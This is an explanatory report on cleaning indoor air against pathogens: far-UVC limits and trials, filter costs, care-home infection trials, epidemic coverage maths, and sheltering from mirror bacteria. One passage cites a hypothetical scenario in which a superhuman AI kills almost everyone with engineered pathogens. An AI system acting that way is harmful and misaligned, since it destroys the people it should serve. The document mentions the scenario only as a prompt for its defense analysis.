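The exposure limit is a dose, the energy that falls on each square centimeter of skin or eye over eight hours. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) and the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) publish the main limits. Both weight each wavelength by how harmful they consider it and cap the weighted total at 3 millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²), as O'Mahoney, Wood and colleagues explain in *Potential harm to the skin from unfiltered krypton chloride 'far-ultraviolet-C' lamps*. The two organizations have disagreed about the weights since 2022.

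| Limit at 222 nanometers | Dose over eight hours | Average intensity | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP | 23 mJ/cm² | 0.8 µW/cm² | 0.13 |
| ACGIH, eyes | 160 mJ/cm² | 5.5 µW/cm² | 0.019 |
| ACGIH, skin | 480 mJ/cm² | 16.6 µW/cm² | 0.006 |

ACGIH used nearly the same figure as ICNIRP until it raised its limits in 2022. In *Expanding the focus of UVC light as an infection prevention tool* (2022), Kaidzu and Tanito say this was the first such change in 50 years and think their own animal experiments may have influenced it. German workplaces must follow limits based on ICNIRP's, but meeting them isn't always enough for workers who are unusually sensitive to ultraviolet light, according to *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023) from SSK, the country's radiation protection commission.

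The limits affect protection because brighter light cleans the air faster. If E is the average intensity in microwatts per square centimeter and k is a microbe's sensitivity in square centimeters per millijoule, the lamp provides 3.6 × k × E eACH. The factor of 3.6 converts microwatts to milliwatts and seconds to hours. In laboratory tests on airborne viruses, Buonanno and colleagues measured k at about 2.4 for mouse norovirus, 12.4 for a human coronavirus and 20 for influenza. A room lit evenly at the ICNIRP limit would then get about 7 eACH against the norovirus, 36 against the coronavirus and 58 against influenza. At the ACGIH eye limit, each figure would be nearly seven times as high. A filter's cleaning rate does not vary this way, because it catches particles of a given size equally well whichever microbe they carry.

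Krypton chloride lamps also emit a little light at longer wavelengths, which penetrates further, so a safe lamp needs an optical filter to block it. O'Mahoney and colleagues warn that unfiltered lamps could harm skin even at doses below one of the official limits.

### What happened in real rooms

In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) hung five filtered lamps from the ceiling of a 32-cubic-meter chamber with three air changes an hour. They released *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously and measured how many live bacteria remained in the air. The last figure in the eACH column, like the others, comes from the formula 3/(3 + e), which gives the share remaining when a lamp adds e eACH.

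| Light level | Highest eight-hour dose at 1.7 meters | Reduction in live bacteria | eACH added |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 415 mJ/cm² | 98.4% | 184 |
| Medium | 26.5 mJ/cm² | 92.0% | 35 |
| Low | 2.65 mJ/cm² | 28.7% | 1.2 |

Advocates of far-UVC often quote the figure of 184 eACH. The setting that produced it met the ACGIH limit for skin, but the brightest spot, directly under a lamp, was well above the limit for eyes. The average dose in the room was about 79 mJ/cm², half the eye limit, so a person who moved around would probably have stayed within it. The medium setting, which produced 35 eACH, is a better guide for anyone who wants to stay near the ICNIRP limit. Eadie and colleagues point out that this is still more than twice what a large purifier would provide in the same chamber. A home-made unit delivering 1,200 cubic meters an hour would provide slightly more, at 37.5 eACH.

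Buonanno and colleagues tested far-UVC light in an occupied room at Columbia University where staff empty used bedding from laboratory mice, which releases mouse norovirus into the air. Over four months, they switched four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks. The air contained 99.8% less infectious virus when the lamps were on (95% confidence interval 98.2 to 99.9).

A simple calculation from this gives 14,800 eACH, which Buonanno and colleagues consider unrealistic because air in the room mixes badly. Their adjusted estimates are 2,960 and 1,480, with an interval of 200 to 3,600 around the second. Even these are far higher than one would predict from the lamps' measured brightness and the microbes' sensitivity in the laboratory, and the chamber results show the same mismatch. Perhaps turbulent air exposes microbes more thoroughly, or the laboratory setup made them seem more resistant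 than they are. Until somebody explains the gap, the lower laboratory-based figures are safer for planning.

The air-cleaning rate also affects whether far-UVC helps at close range. In 2023 the nonprofits 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities suggested that it could interrupt short-range transmission, because the light reaches the air between two people. But at 184 eACH, killing half the microbes takes about 14 seconds, while breath crosses a table in only a few seconds. At 2,960 eACH, killing half would take less than a second. Both tests measured live microbes in the air, not infections, which other trials measure.

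### Long-term safety and ozone

In published studies, people have worked under far-UVC lamps for up to three years without evident harm. *Ocular safety of 222-nm far-ultraviolet-c full-room germicidal irradiation* reports no significant changes in participants' eyes over 36 months of observation and no delayed effects such as cataracts. But the doses stayed within the limit ACGIH used before 2022, so the study is weak evidence that the much higher doses ACGIH now allows are safe.

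Evidence at those doses comes mainly from animals and tissue samples. In one experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, hairless mice prone to skin cancer received 400 mJ/cm² a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks and developed no obvious skin abnormalities. In another, mice that received 25 mJ/cm² a day for eight weeks had minor skin damage detectable only under laboratory examination. Human skin samples have shown slight DNA damage at around 500 mJ/cm², just above the ACGIH skin limit.

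A 2025 study, *Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues*, found signs of broken DNA at doses between 5 and 50 mJ/cm², with more at higher doses. This is a serious concern for treating infections by shining the light into the airways, but less of one for ceiling lamps, whose light doesn't reach the lungs.

Justen concludes in *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* that current evidence supports using the lamps within existing guidelines, but that nobody knows the upper safe limit. Knowing it would be especially valuable early in a severe pandemic, when people might reasonably accept some skin damage in exchange for much cleaner air. ICNIRP's *Annual Report 2025* lists long-term exposure limits below 280 nanometers among the gaps the commission plans to address when it revises its laser guidelines.

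Far-UVC also makes ozone, which irritates the lungs. The light splits oxygen molecules into single atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone. Ozone reacts with vapors from scented products and cleaners to form fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, measured ozone and particles in a conference room of about 42 cubic meters with 1.3 air changes an hour. They reported no significant ozone increase from a single 55-milliwatt lamp, although the room's level rose by almost 3 parts per billion relative to the lounge next door. Four stronger lamps, with about 14 times the output, raised it by 5 to 10 parts per billion. Background ozone in the suite varied between 2 and 20 parts per billion over a day.

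An increase of that size is probably tolerable in a well-ventilated room, but the lamp's benefits might not justify it in a sealed bedroom, where it would last all night. More ventilation or an activated carbon filter reduces the ozone, and an ordinary particle filter removes the fine particles. The light also slowly discolors and weakens some plastics and fabrics.

### Upper-room lamps and glycol vapor

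Upper-room ultraviolet, a method nearly a century old, uses mercury lamps near the ceiling to shine 254-nanometer light across the top of the room. Slats keep the light away from the people below. Body heat, a ceiling fan or the ventilation system carries contaminated air up into the beam and disinfected air back down. Lerner and colleagues cite tests in hospital rooms where the method provided the equivalent of 24 air changes per hour against tuberculosis bacteria, which are harder to kill than influenza or coronaviruses. A fixture costs $900 to $1,600. Lerner and colleagues recommend the method for rooms with high ceilings where people spend much of the day.

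It is unsuitable for most homes. Lerner and colleagues rule it out for rooms with ceilings of 9 feet (2.7 meters) or lower, including the example room with its 2.5-meter ceiling, because it could painfully burn occupants' eyes and skin. It also needs professional installation and steady mixing of the air. It is better suited to hospitals. In October 2026 the Canadian coalition CHAIR (2026) announced pilots of a version with a built-in fan, to test whether it reduces airborne pathogens and the spread of respiratory illness.

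Triethylene glycol, a liquid that theaters use to make fog, may be a much cheaper option. Its vapor inactivates microbes at concentrations too low to see, apparently by drying them out. In chamber tests on a virus that infects bacteria, it was equivalent to 12 to 28 air changes an hour without ventilation and 9 to 16 with it. Lerner and colleagues put the cost of a dispenser at under $300 and the cost of liquid for the example room at about $350 a year, at 12 hours of use a day.

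Researchers first tried glycol vapor in hospitals and barracks in the 1940s. It clearly reduced airborne microbes, but results on infections were mixed. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 2003 that triethylene glycol was reasonably certain to cause no harm to the public. But workers exposed to heavy theatrical fog have reported more respiratory symptoms, and nobody has studied people who breathe low levels every day for years. In *Trialing Far UVC and Glycol Vapors at BIDA*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2025) planned a trial of glycol vapor at a dance he helped organize, aiming for 1 milligram per cubic meter, a tenth of the American workplace limit. He said the trial would test logistics and could not show whether the vapor stopped infections. Keeping the concentration steady is harder in a well-ventilated room, because the vapor leaves with the air.

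### Filters or lamps?

In 2026 Damon Binder, who writes about biological defenses, argued that filters deserve priority over far-UVC. He reasoned that both lower the concentration of live pathogens by the same amount per eACH, and that filters provide each eACH for less money. His comparison assumed a $2,500 far-UVC lamp and the same 75-cubic-meter room as above. Kaufman replied that April in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*. He accepted most of the framework but objected that Binder had left out cheaper lamps, noise and larger rooms.

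Price makes the biggest difference. The Aerolamp, a small far-UVC lamp, costs $500 and would use about $16.50 of electricity over 11,000 hours, or six hours a day for five years. In Kaufman's simulation of Binder's room, it provided 11.6 eACH, or 9.8 on average as it dims. Over five years it would cost $53 per eACH, the same as the cheapest purifier in Binder's comparison, the AirFanta 3Pro. The home-made options cost $79 to $95 per eACH. A $2,500 lamp with similar output would cost about $257 per eACH, so Binder's conclusion was right for the lamp he chose.

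Far-UVC lamps also have the advantage of being silent. Kaufman owns an AirFanta purifier and finds it hard to hold a conversation in the same room when it runs on high. He assumed that people would run purifiers at half speed and get half the cleaning, which doubles the cost per eACH.

The lamp has another advantage in larger rooms. A purifier cleans the same volume of air per hour in any room, so doubling the room's volume halves its eACH. The lamp's eACH falls less because its light passes through more air before hitting a wall.

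| Room | AirFanta, full speed | AirFanta, half speed | Aerolamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m², 2.5-meter ceiling | $53 | $106 | $53 |
| 240 m², 2.5-meter ceiling | $424 | $848 | $270 |
| 240 m², 6-meter ceiling | $1,020 | $2,035 | $370 |

Kaufman's own figures for the lamp in the two larger rooms are $230 and $316, but they seem to leave out the dimming that he counted in the small one. The table includes dimming, and the lamp is still cheaper in both rooms, even compared with a purifier at full speed.

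Binder and Kaufman ended up disagreeing about little. Binder added the Aerolamp to his comparison and agreed about large rooms and noise, but thought Kaufman had overstated how much cleaning a purifier loses at lower speeds. Kaufman pointed to a test in which quieting an AirFanta from 56 to 45 decibels cut its output by 40%, which would make the small-room cost about $88 instead of $106.

A larger uncertainty is how sensitive the pathogen is to far-UVC. Kaufman's 11.6 eACH is the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, and the individual figures run from 0.44 to 44. In the small room, each eACH from the lamp would cost about $1,400 for the least sensitive of these and $14 for the most sensitive. Influenza and the coronavirus in Buonanno and colleagues' tests were both fairly sensitive, but nobody can know in advance how sensitive an engineered pathogen would be. A filter's performance is much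 easier to predict. The lamp figures also come from software that assumes the air is well mixed, and Kaufman's layout in the small room follows the American exposure limits. Where ICNIRP's stricter limits apply, the same lamp might be too bright for long stays.

For a bedroom or living room, a filter is probably a better first purchase than a far-UVC lamp. It also removes smoke, dust and pollen, makes no ozone and raises no unresolved questions about long-term exposure. Lerner and colleagues recommend purifiers or home-made units for low-ceilinged rooms where people spend a lot of time. One of the Aerolamp's founders advises buying a purifier first and adding a lamp later, partly because the purifier's fan mixes the air. Far-UVC makes more sense in a hall, restaurant or waiting room, where enough purifiers would be loud and expensive and most visitors stay for only an hour or two. The staff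 stay much longer, so installers have to take their exposure into account when setting the lamps' brightness.

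## Do cleaner rooms prevent infections, and could they stop an epidemic?

Filters and ultraviolet lamps clearly reduce the number of live microbes in the air, but two large trials in care homes found no clear reduction in infections. Both trials tested fairly weak air cleaning in only some of the rooms people used, so stronger equipment could do much better. Across a whole population, the main limit is likely to be how much transmission happens in places without air cleaning. If even a tenth of transmission happened in such places, an epidemic of a disease as contagious as measles would keep growing.

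### Two trials in care homes

In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues divided each of four South Australian care homes into two zones of about 44 beds. They put ultraviolet devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of both zones, but not in bedrooms. The devices ran for six weeks in one zone and stayed off in the other. After a two-week break the zones swapped, and the homes went through this cycle seven times between August 2021 and November 2023. The devices were a mix of wall- and ceiling-mounted ultraviolet units and fan-driven purifiers, so the trial only partly tested upper-room light.

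*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 95 English care homes either to receive portable HEPA purifiers for one winter or to carry on as usual. Of these, 91 completed the trial. Each home in the purifier group got up to five for its busiest common rooms and one for each of up to 16 residents' bedrooms. Staff recorded residents' symptoms every day. The main analysis covered 1,158 people with a median age of 88, more than half of whom had dementia.

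| | South Australia | England |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Ultraviolet devices | HEPA purifiers |
| Rooms treated | Common areas | Some common rooms and bedrooms |
| Infections in the main analysis | 475 | 832 |
| Rate with air cleaning | 3.81 per zone per cycle | 0.99 per resident per winter |
| Rate without | 4.17 per zone per cycle | 1.04 per resident per winter |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.09) | 0.92 (0.64 to 1.33) |
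| Reduction the trial was designed to detect | 50% | 50% |

The English ratio includes adjustments for differences between homes. Neither ratio is statistically significant.

The Australian team also reported a more favorable result from an analysis they added because the trial had run much longer than planned. Over the 110 weeks, the running total of infections grew by 2.29 a week with the devices on and 2.61 with them off, a significant reduction of 12.2%. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, emphasize this figure and estimate that the devices could prevent about 23,000 infections and 90 deaths a year across Australia.

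That estimate relies too heavily on an analysis the team chose after the fact. The homes recorded 227 infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. If infections occurred independently, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, and modeling the same infections differently can't add much information.

Hay and colleagues also had favorable secondary results but treated them in the opposite way. Among 1,936 other residents, those who had purifiers, in common rooms only, spent about half as many days with fever, delirium or sudden physical decline (ratio 0.49, interval 0.26 to 0.90) and 43% fewer days on antibiotics. Hay and colleagues think both findings are probably false positives, because they ran many comparisons and the same residents had no fewer respiratory infections. That caution seems right to me for both trials, although the main estimates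 lean slightly toward a benefit, as does the English estimate for staff sickness (0.80, interval 0.55 to 1.16).

Some public statements about the English trial overstated the evidence against air filters. In the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, Hay said the trial had "clearly shown that HEPA filters do not prevent respiratory infections" in care homes. The title of Hunter and Brainard (2026), *Air filters don't stop you catching infectious respiratory diseases, landmark study indicates*, is even broader. The trial's interval runs from a 36% reduction in infections to a 33% increase. This rules out the halving that the trial was looking for, but a worthwhile reduction of, say, 25% is still possible, as noted in the trial's own paper.

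### Were the purifiers running?

The most common criticism of the English trial is that the purifiers may have been off much of the time. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard points out that purifiers counted as in use if they were on at 20% of checks, so they might have run only a fifth of the time. The article also quotes the paper's acknowledgment of "low intervention adherence."

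This misreads the paper. The phrase introduces one of six possible explanations for the result, and the paper's next sentence gives evidence against it. The 20% threshold was also just one of two measures. On the other measure, staff recorded the purifiers as in use on a median of 97% of days, with the middle half of values between 89% and 98%.

Those records are limited because they come from a daily check by staff, and no researcher visited to verify them. A purifier that was on in the morning could be off by the afternoon. Rees, Kipping and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff, residents and relatives about this in *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*. One resident with dementia kept turning off the nearest purifier to save electricity, and staff sometimes unplugged a purifier because they needed the socket. In *Lessons learned from using high efficiency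 particulate air (HEPA) filtration units* (2026), a staff member described night cleaners accidentally putting the machines into sleep mode when they wiped the touchscreens. The true running time was probably somewhat lower than recorded, but it seems very unlikely to have been anywhere near 20%.

### Too little clean air, in too few places

A more convincing criticism is that the purifiers were too weak. Hay and colleagues had them run on quiet settings, which supplied 160 cubic meters of clean air an hour in common rooms and 60 in bedrooms. That is about 2 eACH in a 75-cubic-meter lounge or a 30-cubic-meter bedroom. Allen and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech separately estimated 1 or 2 eACH for the trial, compared with the CDC's target of 5. A home-made unit delivering 1,200 cubic meters an hour would have supplied 7.5 times as much clean air as each common-room purifier.

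Hay and colleagues doubt that care homes would have accepted more air cleaning, given the cost, noise and drafts. Rees and colleagues report that residents complained about cold air even on the quiet settings, and that many interviewees weren't worried about infections at all. People would probably put up with more noise in a lethal pandemic.

Even strong air cleaning can't prevent infections that people catch some other way. Suppose a share f of infections comes through air that the devices clean, and cleaning cuts the risk from that air by a factor of k. The share of infections that remains is then

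(1 − f) + f/k.

If ventilation already supplies one air change an hour and a purifier adds 1.5 eACH, the concentration of pathogens in the mixed air falls 2.5-fold, so k is about 2.5. If half of all infections came through that air, 0.5 + 0.5/2.5 = 70% of infections would remain, a 30% reduction. Neither trial was designed to detect an effect that small.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how large f could have been. If k is 2.5, the English trial's estimate of 0.92 implies that about 13% of infections came through the air the purifiers cleaned, and the most favorable end of the interval, 0.64, implies 60%. Both percentages depend on the assumed ventilation, which the trial did not measure.

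In a care home, f is plausibly low because staff wash, dress and feed residents at close range, where purifiers do little. In the Australian trial, residents also slept in untreated bedrooms, and residents and staff could move freely between the treated and untreated zones. An infection caught in the untreated zone could therefore be counted in the treated one.

The share of transmission that is airborne varies between diseases, and researchers disagree about it. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities put it at 90–99% for Covid, 40–80% for influenza and 20–90% for other viruses that cause colds. In experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, a team in Virginia found that rhinovirus, the most common cold virus, spread well by hand contact but mostly failed to spread it through the air, while a team in Wisconsin found the reverse.

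Experiments in which all exposure came through treated air gave much clearer results. In a 1961 study described by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, Johns Hopkins researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to two groups of guinea pigs and passed one group's supply under ultraviolet light. Only the animals that breathed untreated air became infected. In other guinea-pig studies, upper-room lamps in hospitals reduced infections by about 80%. The animals in all these studies never touched a patient or sat face to face with one, so f was essentially 100%.

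The experiments show that cleaning the air can prevent infections when air is the only route of transmission. Evidence on people is weaker. Soldiers in newer barracks with less ventilation had a 45% higher risk of colds than those in older buildings, but the buildings may have differed in other ways.

### Too few independent outbreaks

Low statistical power is also a large part of the explanation. If the 832 infections in the English trial had been independent, the confidence interval would have been roughly 0.80 to 1.05. The actual interval is much wider, mainly because infections come in outbreaks and some homes have far more than others. The trial therefore provided about as much information as 115 independent infections, and reliably detecting a 9% reduction would take about 3,500.

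The Australian interval looks more precise despite the smaller number of infections, but it is probably too narrow. Shoubridge and colleagues had to treat infections as independent events, and their interval is close to what that assumption would give. Allowing for outbreaks would make it wider.

Other flaws in the data are less likely to explain the results. Staff in both trials knew which devices were on, but if they expected them to work, that would tend to exaggerate the benefit. Rees and colleagues suspect that English staff missed some mild infections, because most relied on handovers and care records instead of asking every resident about symptoms. If they missed the same share in both groups, this reduced the trial's power without biasing the ratio. Masks and isolation may have hidden some of the benefit in the first winter, but 65% of the follow-up days came from the third winter,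 after most of those measures had ended.

The most likely explanation is that the devices had a small effect, because they delivered little clean air and missed many exposures, and the trials were too small to detect it. The English team did not measure air quality, so it is unclear whether the purifiers failed to clean the air or people caught infections in other ways.

Earlier research doesn't settle whether air filters prevent infections. According to Hay and colleagues, two systematic reviews concluded that portable filters don't reduce infections in homes and offices. Rees and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe "an absence of evidence" on whether HEPA filters reduce symptomatic infections, which is a much weaker claim.

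A trial in Nova Scotia, Canada, was designed to test far-UVC lamps directly. Groups of 18 to 36 residents in three homes are randomly assigned to far-UVC lamps or matching placebo lights, according to Veeva's trial listing, *Far UVC light devices in long term care facilities to reduce infections*. The placebo makes expectations less likely to influence what staff report. But the lamps are again only in common areas, and three homes are unlikely to have enough separate outbreaks to reveal a modest benefit.

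The trials suggest that one small purifier on its quietest setting probably won't prevent many infections. They are weaker evidence about homes that run several purifiers at high speed, especially if one person is isolating in a separate room and shares only air with the others.

### How much of society would need cleaner air?

A 9% reduction in transmission would stop an epidemic only if R were already below about 1.10. Cleaning the air much more thoroughly, and in most buildings, could reduce transmission further. The formula for infections in a care home also applies to a whole population if f is the share of transmission that happens in cleaned spaces.

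An infected person would normally infect R0 others. Of these infections, (1 − f) × R0 happen elsewhere and continue as before, while f × R0 happen in cleaned spaces and fall to f × R0/k. Adding them gives

R = R0 × [(1 − f) + f/k].

Growth stops when R falls to 1, which requires coverage of f = (1 − 1/R0)/(1 − 1/k). If k is smaller than R0, f exceeds 100%, so even complete coverage would not be enough.

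| Reduction in cleaned spaces | Coverage needed, R0 = 2 | R0 = 2.79 (original Covid virus) | R0 = 15 (similar to measles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 67% | 86% | Not possible |
| 10-fold | 56% | 71% | Not possible |
| 18-fold | 53% | 68% | 99% |
| Complete | 50% | 64% | 93% |

Beyond a certain point, better equipment helps much less than wider coverage. When R0 is 2, going from a 10-fold reduction to complete elimination lowers the coverage needed to bring R below 1 by only six percentage points. When R0 is 15 and coverage is 90%, even perfect cleaning leaves R at 1.5.

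The 18-fold figure comes from Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. He suggested that several defenses together could reduce the R0 of airborne diseases "by perhaps 10-20x," enough to stop all existing ones from spreading, including measles. In his estimate, better air would contribute a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18.

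Only the factor of 4 comes from cleaner air. Buterin offers the numbers as an illustration and doesn't derive them. The claim about measles holds only near the top of the range. If R0 is 15, a 10-fold reduction would leave R at 1.5. If R0 is 20, the figure 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities use for measles, even an 18-fold reduction would leave R at 1.1. Existing immunity would help against measles itself, but probably not against a new pathogen that spreads as easily.

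Coverage matters even more. Under the simple formula, an 18-fold reduction that covers 90% of transmission lowers R from 15 to 15 × (0.1 + 0.9/18) = 2.25. This assumes that the three defenses all miss the same 10%. If each misses a random 10% independently, the others still cover most of what it misses, and R is R0 × (1 − 3f/4) × (1 − 2f/3) × (1 − f/3), where f is the fraction of transmission each defense covers.

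| Coverage of each defense | R0 = 15, same gaps | R0 = 15, unrelated gaps | R0 = 2, same gaps | R0 = 2, unrelated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9 | 5.2 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

If the gaps are unrelated, the coverage needed falls from about 53% to 35% for a pathogen with an R0 of 2, but only from about 99% to 97% for one with an R0 of 15. The gaps would probably overlap a good deal, because a town or country that can't afford air cleaning is also likely to lack rapid tests.

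Buterin acknowledges that some of these measures may be unrealistic to deploy soon, but argues that a world with superhuman AI could install them quickly. The multiplication is reasonable under that assumption, but very optimistic as a forecast for today's buildings.

### Is a fourfold reduction from cleaner air realistic?

To cut the concentration of airborne pathogens to a quarter, a room with one air change per hour needs 3 more equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), which an ordinary purifier can supply. A room that already has six needs 18 more. Even perfect air cleaning can cut total transmission to a quarter only if at least 75% of transmission happens through air that someone can clean. Covid may meet that condition, but influenza might not.

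Air cleaning prevents a smaller share of infections when exposure is very heavy, for example when people spend all day in a crowded room with someone who sheds a lot of virus. This is a particular problem with the most contagious pathogens. In the Wells-Riley model, the chance of infection is 1 − e⁻ᴰ, where D is the average number of infectious doses that a person inhales. If D is 0.1, a fourfold reduction in concentration lowers the chance from 9.5% to 2.5%, which prevents almost three-quarters of infections. If D is 5, the same reduction lowers the chance only from 99.3% to 71%.

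### Where the 68% estimate comes from

The best-known published estimate of what mass deployment could achieve comes from the 2023 report by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities. It put the reduction in transmission of a measles-like pathogen at 68%, which is the product of three assumptions:

- 95% of transmission happens indoors.
- 80% happens in public spaces, such as offices, schools, gyms and restaurants.
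- Ideal use of ventilation, filters and germicidal light in those spaces prevents 90% of transmission there.

Multiplying these gives 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68.4%. In the formula, f is 76% and k is 10. With an R0 of 20, R would fall to about 6.3, so the epidemic would still grow very quickly. Even perfect cleaning would leave R at 4.8, because the other 24% of transmission would continue.

The report called the calculation "extremely rough," and the 90% is its weakest part. A building with two air changes an hour would need another 18 eACH to cut the concentration tenfold. The figure also assumes no transmission by touch and, unless far-UVC light can interrupt it, little during close conversation. The 80% is uncertain because if offices and schools closed during an outbreak, a larger share of transmission would occur in homes, where the program would have no effect.

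Households could fill some of that gap. If homes achieved the same tenfold reduction, coverage would rise from 76% to 95% and the overall reduction from 68% to about 86%. But people who live together share beds, meals and bathrooms, so a tenfold reduction is even less realistic at home than in an office.

Rethink Priorities replaced the estimate after expert reviewers commented on the report. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks revised* gives a reduction of 30–75% for respiratory illnesses in general, with a median of 52.5%, and describes parts of the earlier version as "misphrased, misleading, or mathematically underspecified." It still assumes ideal adoption in all public buildings in the United States, at a cost of $120 billion to $420 billion. The new median is the midpoint of the range, so it shouldn't be taken as a precise result. A reduction of 52.5% would stop a disease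 with an R0 below about 2.1. The threshold would be about 1.4 with a 30% reduction and 4 with a 75% reduction.

Some computer models predict larger benefits. The 2023 report describes a simulation of Hong Kong in which five extra air changes an hour in all public buildings cut total smallpox infections by about 97% in a scenario with medium transmission. In another model, raising ventilation to as much as 12 air changes an hour reduced a hypothetical virus's R0 from about 10 to below 1. In a third, however, 15 additional air changes an hour reduced R0 by only 60–80%. Many such models assume that air mixes perfectly, and few have been checked against real outbreaks, so their results are best read as what might be possible if nearly all transmission occurred through shared room air.

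Air cleaning can still be valuable if R stays above 1, because it slows the spread. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, each round of infections takes five days, and cleaner air cuts transmission by 52.5%. With an R0 of 2.79, the time until a single round reaches a million people grows from about 67 days to 245, well past the US government's 130-day vaccine target. With an R0 of 15, it grows only from about 26 days to 35.

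## Could a household shelter from a pathogen that persists outdoors?

A household could probably use materials it already owns to make the air in one room much cleaner than the air outside. Nobody knows whether that would be enough against a pathogen that lives in soil, water and dust. In an ordinary epidemic, opening a window dilutes what an infected visitor breathes out, but when the pathogen is widespread outdoors, opening a window lets it in. The household would need a constant supply of filtered air, and enough water, food and electricity to stay inside.

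### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. In mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, the handedness of these molecules would be reversed.

Enzymes and immune receptors recognize other molecules by their shape, so they would often fail to bind a mirror-image version, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. Patel and colleagues draw on a December 2024 technical report by Katarzyna Adamala and other scientists. The report suggests that some mirror bacteria could escape the organisms that normally eat bacteria, infect many kinds of animals and plants, and multiply inside them because immune defenses don't respond. In the worst case described in *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defending against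 engineered pathogens, one such organism might spread around the world within several months. An accident could do as much damage as an attack. Scientists who have studied the risk broadly agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria.

The size of the danger is very uncertain because no mirror bacteria exist to study. They would have few predators, but they would still have to compete with other microbes for nutrients, and even the most common species of bacteria usually makes up a small share of those in outdoor air. The nose and airways also trap many particles, so it might take more than one bacterium to cause an infection. Patel and colleagues make much more pessimistic assumptions. In their scenario, a single particle is enough to infect someone, and within a year of release the air contains as many mirror bacteria as it does natural bacteria today, about a million per cubic meter.

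### Filters, pressure and an entry routine

In a clean room, a fan pushes outdoor air in through a filter, which raises the pressure so that air leaks out through gaps instead of in. Sealing the gaps helps the fan maintain the pressure. The incoming air also supplies oxygen and carries away carbon dioxide. High-security germ laboratories do the reverse, keeping their air pressure low so that air leaks inward and germs stay inside.

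People coming in from outside need an airlock, such as a small hallway with a door at each end. They would shut the outer door, keep their respirator on while a purifier cleaned the air, disinfect anything they carried, and take off their outer clothes before opening the inner door. If the hallway holds 5 cubic meters and the purifier delivers 300 cubic meters an hour, it provides 60 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). Reducing airborne contamination 1,000-fold then takes about seven minutes (ln 1,000 / 60 ≈ 0.115 hours). The purifier does not remove dust from shoes and clothes.

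Wind is a serious problem because it can push outdoor air in through gaps despite the fan. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a guide by a specialist who has sealed about 2,000 buildings in the northeastern United States, suggests that an indoor pressure 25 pascals above the outdoor level would protect most houses. A 23-kilometer-an-hour wind hitting a wall head-on exerts roughly that pressure, and a 46-kilometer-an-hour gust exerts about 100 pascals.

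The guide also gives typical leakage rates, which specialists measure by using a fan to suck air out of a house until the pressure inside is 50 pascals lower than outside. The third column below converts these rates to a 25-pascal difference, using the usual assumption that halving the pressure difference cuts leakage by about 36%.

| House | Leakage at 50 pascals (m³/hour) | Airflow needed for 25 pascals (m³/hour) | What its own fans can move (m³/hour) |
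|---|---|---|---|
| Older house, northeastern US | 6,800 | 4,300 | 1,400–3,400 |
| The same house after thorough sealing | 4,500 | 2,900 | 1,400–3,400 |
| Very airtight modern house | 510–1,360 | 320–870 | 170–680 |

Even after professional sealing, only a strong furnace fan could pressurize the older house, and a dense filter would reduce the fan's airflow. The fans in the airtight house would have to be modified so that both blow inward. Many households would do better to seal off a single room, which has fewer leaks and gets some shelter from the wind if it is deep inside the building. Ulrik Horn's *A Mirror Bio Shelter Might Cost as Little as USD10,000* (2024) proposes putting an inflatable plastic tent inside a garage, barn or large living room for the same reason. Horn co-wrote the RAND study and had started a company to sell such shelters.

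Sealing even one window can be awkward. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, the blogger chillphysicsenjoyer describes trying it in a British flat. A tarpaulin came loose because the tape wouldn't stick to the brick. Rigid insulation foam was easy to cut and fitted better, but the blogger had no way to attach it without damaging the wall and hadn't yet installed a fan or filter.

A strip of tissue paper can show which way the air is flowing. NREL, an American government laboratory, recommends holding one at the gap under the door of a sick person's room, where it should blow inward. At the door of a room being kept clean, it should blow outward. The test doesn't show whether the pressure is high enough to resist wind, or whether the air is clean.

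### Adding up the particles

Patel and colleagues first calculate how much cleaner the room's air is than the air outdoors. Let S be the rate at which filtered air is supplied, L the rate at which air leaks in, and λ the rate at which indoor purifiers clean the air, all in room volumes per hour. E is the share of particles that the intake filter catches, and C is the outdoor concentration.

1. The filtered supply adds C × S(1 − E) particles an hour per cubic meter of room, and leaks add C × L.
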